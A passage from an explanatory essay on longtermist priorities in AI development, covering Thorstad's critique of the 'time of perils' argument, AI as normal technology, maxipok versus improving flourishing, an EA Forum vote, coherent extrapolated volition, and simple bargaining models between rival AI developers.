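| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

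The leverage argument works only if AI is dangerous now and leaves the world safe later. If AI carried only a 0.1% risk of extinction, cutting that risk by a tenth would be worth one century, even if the risk in each later century were just 0.01%. If AI were dangerous but every later century were equally dangerous, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. Work on improving the future, rather than ensuring there is one, similarly depends on how long the improvement lasts. An improvement with a one-in-five chance of being undone each century lasts five centuries on average.

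### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. He sees no detailed account of how growing wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on clean air, but in the economic model behind this hope, danger comes from consumption, while the largest risks seem to come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole.

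The argument that matters most here is that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. It is the strongest reason to expect a safe future, but Thorstad leaves it aside as too large for the paper. The stable institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would manage risk in roughly this way, if someone could build them. They would also fix their founders' values in place, which could make the future permanently bad.

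Some readers thought Thorstad was asking too much. In the comments on the EA Forum version of the paper, one argued that permanently high risk would be just as surprising as a brief dangerous period, or "time of perils", because humanity's long survival means the risk must have been low in the past, and a risk that rose could fall again. Another reader answered that risk could also keep rising, or rise and fall indefinitely. The first reader admitted to overlooking the possibility that risk could rise and fall indefinitely, but still doubted that anyone could be nearly certain there is no time of perils without looking at the evidence.

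The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis need not be likely to matter. In the example above, a 1% chance of gaining 200 centuries has an expected value of two centuries, 20 times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that 1% is not a modest probability for a claim with so many parts. Risk must be very high now, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He thinks such a claim should get a tiny probability until someone argues for a higher one. Yetter-Chappell responds that Thorstad's confidence about the distant future also needs defending.

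If the probability of a safe future is above 1 in 2,000, that possibility adds more to the value of the effort than the 0.1 centuries available under constant risk. Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but a probability below 1 in 2,000 would require a good deal of confidence that AI could not make civilisation secure. At exactly 1 in 2,000, however, the effort is worth only about 0.2 centuries in total, too little to justify calling AI overwhelmingly important.

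### AI as a normal technology

Thorstad asks whether the danger will end, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a single dangerous moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal even though both transformed society.

They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which each move at their own pace. Researchers invent a method such as the large language model, companies turn it into products such as code editors, and people and organisations slowly learn to use them. In safety-critical fields, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, according to a summary of the essay, because organisations and regulators can only change so fast. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they write that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects.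 They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and their main policy for catastrophic risk is resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures and recover.

If they are right, people will have decades to correct mistakes, and a short lead will bring little advantage. That would weaken both the case for racing and the case for treating AI as the main point of leverage.

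The view that AI is a normal technology does not depend on slow progress in the laboratory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won the view new supporters, since one product release should not change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive release should not refute the view.

But the evidence from 2026 covers more than one release. The share of Anthropic's research led by its own models rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and that is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI company is the easiest possible place for AI to spread, since its users are experts and it has no regulator to satisfy, and that people still supervised the work. They also coauthored a paper that, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported, proposes measuring agents'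 reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A system that is usually right can speed up research, where people check the results, long before it can safely run a power station unsupervised.

This is a good argument that AI will change hospitals and power stations slowly. It is a less convincing reply to the leverage argument, which does not need AI to spread through the whole economy. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the result gives one company or government a decisive military advantage, slow adoption in hospitals makes no difference. The military advantage is the doubtful step, because weapons need factories, tests and soldiers who trust them, and those are subject to the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The figures for 2026 make very fast invention more plausible, but nobody has yet seen it produce such an advantage.

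A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but MacAskill's warning about motivated reasoning applies equally to people who have built careers on the opposite view.

### Competition without end

Even fast and dramatic change might not last. Karnofsky's worry about continuing competition between societies is a response to a criticism by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. This criticism suggests a future in which population grows until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive.

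Karnofsky calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. He describes three kinds of long-run future: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition produces a predictable winner, or events stay open and unpredictable. He argues that if what happens this century determines which of these we get, it could still be the most important century, because even an open future would result from choices made now.

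Karnofsky's argument works only if the choice lasts. If a society that stays open this century can still fall into lock-in or ruthless competition in the next, the decisive moment may come later. Karnofsky mentions that people could set up permanent safeguards against both, but such safeguards are themselves a kind of lock-in. His argument therefore still requires something to be permanent, though it doesn't require governments to lock in their preferred values.

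If nobody could ever prevent the competition Hanson describes, creating AI would offer little leverage over the long-run future. Karnofsky himself considers lock-in a less serious weak point than the claim that advanced AI would change the world very quickly or very much, and Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to that claim.

### Other places to put the effort

After AI, engineered pandemics are the most obvious candidate for a point of leverage over the long-run future. MacAskill reports that misaligned superintelligence accounts for almost two thirds of the 1-in-6 existential risk Ord estimates for this century. All other risks make up the remaining six or so percentage points, and people who make such estimates consider engineered pathogens a leading concern.

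Under Thorstad's formula, a given reduction in extinction risk this century is equally valuable whatever the source of the risk, which is a problem for anyone who thinks AI alone matters. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries, whether the reduction comes from safer AI or from better defences against pathogens. If AI would eventually make the world safe, preventing any earlier extinction becomes more valuable, because a pandemic that killed everyone first would forfeit the same future. Work on AI should therefore take priority only if it removes more risk than the same effort spent elsewhere. Ord's estimates suggest that AI poses more risk than other threats, but they do not measure how much of it an extra year of work would remove.

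Nuclear war is a weaker rival to AI on these terms. In his 2015 talk, Parfit thought it probably was not among the ways human history might soon end. If survivors rebuilt, most of the long-run future would remain. A war could still matter greatly by changing which countries survived to build advanced AI and how much they trusted one another when they did.

Political institutions might shape the future without any new technology. Thorstad grants that an international body founded today could reduce risk for several centuries. But in his simplest model, removing all risk for *N* centuries adds only *N* centuries of value. He also finds it hard to believe that such a body, or its descendants, would still be working in millions of years. AI makes such long-lasting institutions more plausible, since a government might use it to preserve its own. Constitutional reform before AGI could then have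 great leverage, but mainly by affecting how AI is built and who controls it.

The last alternative is to save. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and MacAskill adds that later people may make better use of it. In his example, someone with a 60% chance of spending a sum well should hand it to a successor with an 80% chance. But by the same arithmetic, they should spend it themselves if the successor has more than a 25% chance of never getting to use it.

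Saving is therefore a good plan for people who expect the decisive time to be centuries away. Over ten years, the same 5% annual return increases the money by only 63%, and a saver who waits too long may miss the important choices about AI. Someone unsure of the date could spend some of the money on AI now and save the rest in case Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

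## Reducing catastrophe or aiming for the best outcome

Anyone working on the creation of advanced AI has to choose between trying to make catastrophe less likely, accepting any tolerable future that follows, and trying to bring about the best possible future. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that favours the first aim. He called it maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

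Bostrom originally described maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", because people have moral aims besides preventing disaster (quoted in Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*, a post that introduced a debate on the EA Forum).

### Futures that pass and futures that fail

Maxipok is the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, with all acceptable outcomes counted equally. Someone who follows it would therefore choose a plan with a 95% chance of a dull but decent civilisation over one with a 94% chance of a magnificent one.

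Maxipok removes most of an AI developer's reasons to race. In the earlier calculation, a developer did better by hurrying if it gave its rival's future a low enough score. Under maxipok, that score doesn't matter. The developer compares only its chances of avoiding catastrophe, which are 90% if it is careful and 75% if it hurries, so it should be careful however much it dislikes its rival.

The exception is a rival whose victory would be an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship. Then only the developer's own success avoids catastrophe. Its chance of success is 45% if it is careful (0.9 × 0.5) and 60% if it hurries (0.75 × 0.8), so maxipok now favours racing. A developer can therefore accept maxipok and still compete hard if it believes its rival's victory would be catastrophic.

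The practical appeal of maxipok is that people can follow it together without agreeing about much else. A devout Catholic and a secular libertarian would design very different societies for the year 3000, but neither wants everyone to die before then. Governments share this interest, and MacAskill tried to estimate its value in a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so by that measure Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a disaster that killed them all. Tremlett replied that officials use the number to choose between small safety projects, and that it means little outside that purpose. The objection is fair, but it affects the size of the estimate more than the claim that nearly everyone wants to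 avoid such a disaster.

Even if all developers want to avoid catastrophe, they may disagree about who should pay to prevent it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described reducing existential risk as a global public good, a kind of good that markets tend to undersupply. A developer that delays a product for six months of safety tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors benefit from a safer world and may also win some of the developer's customers.

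### When preventing extinction makes the future worse

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that maxipok can lead people to choose the worse of two options. They compare an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the expected value of any action is *P* times *K*. The difference between the action and the baseline then splits into two parts:

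overall impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Setting the value of the future without a world government at 1, the overall impact is

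(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

So the world government makes the future about 4% worse in expectation, but someone following maxipok would still support it. They would support it even if it halved the value of the future, as long as the result was not a catastrophe.

The result depends on the risk being small. If terrorists had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the same government would be worth +0.05, and maxipok would give the right answer. In debates about AI, where many people put the risk at 10% or more, a permanent loss of 5% would often be worth accepting for safety. The formula is useful because people have to state the size of the loss to use it.

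### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would be safe to follow if all futures without a catastrophe were about equally good. K_x and K_b would then be almost the same whatever anyone did, and trajectory impact would be close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. If it is true, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody can steer it to a value in between, for example by creating a world government that made it exactly 5% worse.

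There are serious arguments for Dichotomy, though it is hard to believe at first, since a dictator with permanent control of the world could presumably make it wonderful, dreadful or anything in between. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

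A more careful argument for convergence is that selfish wants are satisfied fairly quickly, while the wish to do good can absorb any amount of money. An immensely rich civilisation might therefore spend nearly everything on moral aims even if its members cared about them only slightly. However, some selfish wants have no limit. People might want to own as many star systems as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral aims can also be mistaken, and a devout civilisation might spend its surplus on endless temples. These objections don't show how often societies would fail to converge. But Dichotomy requires near certainty that they will converge, so a substantial chance of failure is enough to defeat this argument for it.

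Dichotomy might also be true if value has a ceiling that most successful futures would come close to. An ordinary utopia might have a hundred billion happy people living freely and at peace on a restored Earth. MacAskill and Assadi share the common intuition that people should not give this up for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. If that is right, the ordinary utopia already has a sizeable share of all possible value.

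The ceiling can't be too low or too high, though. If it is too low, the world may already be near it, and survival would add little. If it is too high, many good futures fall far short of it. There is also no obvious floor on how bad the future could be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy society in one system is close to the ceiling, then filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that society is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of this would make humanity's survival bad on average, so preventing extinction would be a mistake.

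MacAskill is still drawn to the idea of a ceiling on value. In the symposium he considered swapping an ordinary utopia for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. Without a ceiling, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought taking it would be problematic. He called the subject "impossibility theorem territory" and said that the opposite view has serious problems too.

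The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be so much better than every other use that only a future devoted to it is worth much. This argument needs neither convergence nor a ceiling. Their test is whether other likely uses with positive value produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources. In one survey, over half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that extreme experiences can be far more intense than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some pleasant feelings seem to follow the same pattern.

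A thought experiment also counts against the idea that the best possible experience is several thousand times better than anything people now enjoy. Someone must choose between ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of their life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. If the idea were true, the three days would be the better choice, but MacAskill and Assadi think most people would choose the ten years, or at least be unsure. They end up agnostic, which seems right, because all this evidence comes from human beings, and the future may contain minds that can feel far more.

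They also make two objections that apply more widely. One is that different groups may control different parts of space. If people who wanted to produce valorium held 30% of resources, and everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future by a thirtieth without changing the risk of catastrophe. This objection is strongest if a few large groups divide space between them. With millions of small groups, good and bad choices might average out to much the same total in most futures, and something like Dichotomy would hold again.

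The other objection is that we should be uncertain whether futures are all or nothing or vary smoothly in value. Someone who gives some weight to each view should, on balance, expect a spread of possible values. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that the all-or-nothing view deserves extra weight if it implies that the best futures are much better. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who gives extra weight to a theory because it makes valorium a thousand times better than other things should give even more to one that makes it a hundred thousand times better, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

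### Other defences of maxipok

In the symposium, Mogensen raised the worry that Maxipok could also be right because only catastrophes have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, but changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. They were discussing the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, and MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for that this century at roughly 1% to 5%. His claim could therefore hold even if lock-in is fairly unlikely.

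Even if Mogensen is right, the resulting rule differs from maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, altruists should maximise the chance that some civilisation survives. As MacAskill and Assadi note, this rule would not justify work on AI alignment, because civilisation would probably continue under misaligned AI.

A simpler defence of maxipok is that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. Such a rule can fail in an invented case and still be the best one available, so critics have to supply a better one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists work on "grand challenges", defined as events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital minds and the division of outer space. But anyone who applies this test has to estimate how good entire futures would be, which maxipok does not require.

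How much the two rules differ also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom included "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation survives but gradually loses almost everything people value. Maxipok therefore already included preventing institutions that would waste 99.9% of the future's potential, even if nobody died, but not preventing a permanent loss of 5%. The dispute is mainly about losses between those two.

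### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill thinks the losses in this middle range are enormous. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a Forethought series, he treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing, *F*, is how good the future will be if people avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future. He illustrates the argument with *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, and says these are close to his own views.

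On those figures, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future ideal while leaving the risk unchanged would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Nobody could do either completely, but raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

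The weak figure is the 10%, which MacAskill bases on philosophical arguments that a near-ideal future is a narrow target and that later generations are unlikely to find it. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on value might say 90%, which would make improving the future the smaller problem. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, gives a range. With survival at 65% and flourishing at 50%, the problem of flourishing is only 1.9 times as large as the problem of survival, but with survival at 99% and flourishing at 1%, it is 9,801 times as large. This range shows how much the result depends on the estimates, but not which estimates to use.

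The same supplement sets a very low threshold for survival. A future counts as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a civilisation that achieved 1% of its potential would count as having survived. Many people would call that outcome an existential catastrophe. Raising the threshold would reclassify some gains in flourishing as gains in survival.

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds people save from catastrophe are likely to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so flourishing in the future it saves averages only about 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then about a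 fifth as valuable as it looked. They accept that higher risk could instead go with a better future. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than people now realise, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that escaped it could also be much better.

### How the risk of AI takeover changes the comparison

The survival estimates MacAskill cites are fairly reassuring. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he mentions a 1% risk of extinction this century from a survey of superforecasters, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Ord's 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. The first two exclude catastrophes that people would survive, such as an AI takeover that left some alive. Some of the people most worried about AI give much higher estimates. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, said in the symposium that without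 an enforced moratorium, misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out all life on Earth this century.

The gain from perfect flourishing is *S*(1 − *F*), and the gain from certain survival is (1 − *S*)*F*. Dividing one by the other shows how many times larger the problem of flourishing is:

*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

| Risk of catastrophe | If flourishing is 10% | If flourishing is 50% |
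|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The two problems are the same size when *S* equals *F*. If flourishing is 10%, survival is the larger problem only when the risk of catastrophe is above 90%, which is Colbourn's estimate of that risk. Comparing the value of one extra percentage point of each gives the same threshold, but at a 20% risk, flourishing then matters 8 times as much as survival instead of 36 times.

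So MacAskill's conclusion holds even if one is fairly pessimistic about AI, provided that *F* is low and that people can improve the future as easily as they can make it safe. Suppose the same effort removes only a tenth as large a share of the problem when it goes to flourishing as when it goes to survival. With flourishing at 10%, working on survival then does more good once the risk passes about 47%. If the effort is only a hundredth as effective, working on survival does more good even at a risk of 20%. Someone who fears AI takeover and doubts that anyone can steer the distant future can therefore accept MacAskill's estimate of *F* and still reject his priorities.

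### The EA Forum vote of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum asked its users whether they agreed with a statement Tremlett had set out in advance, that it is better "on the margin" to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive. Users placed their icons on a front-page banner along a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and explained their positions in comments. They were to consider the best use of the next talented person or funder who had no preference between the two. "Our" meant all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI.

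That definition caused trouble because intelligent life from Earth would not be extinct if AI killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy. In the comments in Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, people handled this differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but voted on the side of better futures because he expected AI itself to survive most such disasters. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the statement's meaning, ignored it, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Two people with the same fear of AI takeover could therefore vote on opposite sides. During the week, Tremlett considered a clarification that would have counted a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction.

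The organisers published the final distribution as a picture in *Best of*, their round-up of the week. The distribution is weak evidence for either side of the argument. The voters were self-selected readers of a forum for effective altruists, so they were not a representative sample of experts or the public, and possibly not even of effective altruists. They could see other people's icons before placing their own. They were also answering different questions, so even a large majority would have been hard to interpret.

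The comments are more useful because they show where people who know the arguments disagree. Commenters repeatedly raised tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Buck, one of the voters, thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another voter, Bella, favoured work on extinction mostly because of tractability. Peter Wildeford doubted that the two kinds of work were as separate as the question implied, since most policy work on global catastrophes deals with many dangers short of extinction.

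### Can people agree on how to improve the future?

MacAskill considers the low tractability of work on flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he is not confident that flourishing should come first. He and Trammell guess that flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention than survival and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out. A company can fund alignment research without anyone's permission, but rules on digital minds or the ownership of distant stars would need governments to agree. Some of these rules would also go against the interests of people alive now, who might prefer AI to have no rights.

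Their best reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. Ten years earlier, they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it. Years of research and new organisations changed that. But a field that takes years to build is of little use if superintelligence arrives first. They accept that the most neglected work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, which was easier to assume when they wrote in 2025 than after AI research accelerated in 2026.

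Politics may be a bigger obstacle than time. In the symposium, Tyler John, a researcher who advises philanthropists, described attempts to change the long-run future as "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", a view he called cynical and oversimplified. Tremlett, explaining his vote, was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one. He thought visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. A forum user called jackva wrote that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could drive away allies, even though most work on existential risk also improves the futures in which people survive.

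MacAskill agrees that committing now to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. A developer with this aim has much less reason to race for the sake of its own ideals, because imposing them would close off the other futures that viatopia is meant to keep open. It could still want to win to stop a less scrupulous rival from imposing its ideals. People with strong and definite values may also not want to keep every option open, and they would need some other reason to give up the chance of getting everything they want.

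## When groups with different values gain by sharing the outcome

One reason to give up that chance is that people may get more of what they want, on average, by sharing control of the future than by fighting for all of it. Someone who fights may lose, and a race to build superintelligence may end in a disaster that leaves nothing to win.

### A goal that rivals could accept

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for the first superintelligence that he hoped people with very different values could accept. The AI's makers would have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. They would not give it their own morality.

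Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "volition" with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. An AI following CEV would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Strong, clear preferences would count for more, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop or ask a programmer.

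Yudkowsky said one of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial goals. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to distrust their present beliefs and consult all of humanity. He thought they would give him the same advice, and concluded that he should follow it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) applies a similar test to policy. Two rivals might each have an unusually strong reason to harm the other as superintelligence approached, but nobody would want "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" as a general rule.

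This reasoning appeals most to people who don't know who will build the AI. A developer that is nearly sure of finishing first may see little benefit in a rule that restrains everyone. Yudkowsky also accepted that the programmers' choice of method could have huge effects, so developers could still have a reason to fight over it. He wrote that he didn't know whether two careful projects would be unable to agree.

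People's wishes might also diverge as they think for longer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for. Even two utilitarians who wanted as much happiness as possible would need to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of mind produced them most efficiently.

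CEV might then produce only a short list of protections. Yudkowsky partly expected this, and guessed that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them, which in practice is close to maxipok. A note in his essay says the essay was obsolete after two days. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends the goal only to someone extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence yet.

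### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes a less demanding standard, the common good principle. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only if it will benefit everyone and serve moral ideals that most people share. A developer could adopt it without knowing how to calculate anyone's volition.

*Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, gives his reasons for developers to work together. Developers who are not racing can spend more on safety, share what they learn about it and move more slowly, which gives everyone else time to respond. They also avoid the damage from conflict over the race. Bostrom thinks it is better to agree early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. But at that stage few people think the project is important enough to need an agreement, so a statement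 of principle may be all that is feasible.

Bostrom suggests that an international project might need extreme security, perhaps almost complete isolation from the world. In the same summary, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that such secrecy makes less sense if AI improves slowly over many years. He also questions whether safety must slow development, since customers may prefer safer products. A member of the reading group objected that everyone would support the principle until someone gained an advantage, and that party would be unlikely to share.

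### Trading between moral views

People who reject any common ideal can still accept a bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. She starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

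Opponents on the same issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can work even if both are overconfident about their own campaigns. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original plan as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. They should still switch if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

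*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to a race for AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could remove most of the suffering while sparing what the ecologists value most. If each side scored this compromise at 60, both would prefer it to the race.

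How they divide the gains depends on their relative strength. In another version, Tomasik gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. The ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34, compared with 80 and 20 if they fight.

### How large a share to accept

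Even if two sides want exactly the same resources, a bargain can benefit both by making disaster less likely. The following calculation uses invented numbers and is not taken from any of these writers. A developer has a chance *q* of winning a race. The world avoids disaster with probability *s* if the developers race and *c* if they cooperate. The developer values the future in proportion to its own share of control, so complete control is worth 1 and half is worth 0.5. Disaster and complete control by its rival are both worth 0. Valuing these two outcomes equally is the highest level of what race models call enmity.

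Racing is worth *q* × *s*. Cooperating in return for a share *x* is worth *c* × *x*. So the developer should accept any share above

*q* × *s* / *c*

If *s* is 60%, *c* is 90% and each developer is equally likely to win, the minimum share is 0.5 × 0.6/0.9, or one third of the future. Two such developers need two thirds between them, which leaves a third to bargain over.

But if both think they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 53%, and no deal is possible. In general, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than *c*/*s*, which here is 150%. If racing were as safe as cooperating, the limit would be 100%, and any overconfidence would prevent a deal. A developer that underestimates the danger of racing therefore asks for too much even if it judges its rival's strength correctly.

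Agreement is easier if returns diminish, meaning that each extra share of the future matters less than the one before. The table shows the smallest share each developer would accept. A deal is possible only if both would accept 50% or less.

| How value grows with a developer's share | Both expect even odds | Both expect an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root (diminishing returns) | 11% | 28% |
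| In proportion | 33% | 53% |
| As the square (increasing returns) | 58% | 73% |

With diminishing returns, even the two overconfident developers can agree. Tomasik compares this to insurance. Someone who mainly wants to live forever needs only a tiny part of the universe, and a compromise could give them a far better chance of getting it than the small chance they would have by trying to win everything.

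At the other extreme, Tomasik imagines someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size. This person would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe than be sure of getting half. He thinks such people are rare, and even they could sometimes agree by drawing lots. Ord suggests a lottery when no single plan suits both parties. If two developers with even odds cooperated on safety and then drew lots for control, each would have a 45% chance of a safe future it controlled, compared with 30% from racing. The loser would have to accept the result, though.

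It is unclear whether returns to wealth would keep diminishing after AGI, since money might buy extra years of life, for example, rather than more entertainment than people have time for. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that very rich people may already have everything that is easy to provide, leaving only wants whose satisfaction grows in proportion to resources. This is another reason to bargain early, while modest gains still matter to everyone.

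### Why opposites may trade more easily

Two groups that disagree completely about what is good can both get most of what they want if they want different resources. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people want an ordinary utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, both could get almost everything they wanted. Groups might also want resources at different times. One might want the nearest star systems for people alive now, while another might gladly wait for distant ones. They might also differ in how much risk they would take.

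Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. If one values only bliss and the other mainly values wisdom, they could create beings that have both. But similar values can make this harder. Two believers who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may gain less by cooperating with each other than either would by cooperating with an environmentalist.

The biggest difficulty arises when groups believe that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If two such groups disagree about the most efficient use of matter, each will consider any mixture of the two uses partly wasteful. They may still cooperate to avoid a disaster, as in the calculation above, but trade will add little to what each could do with its own share.

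### What compromise cannot repair

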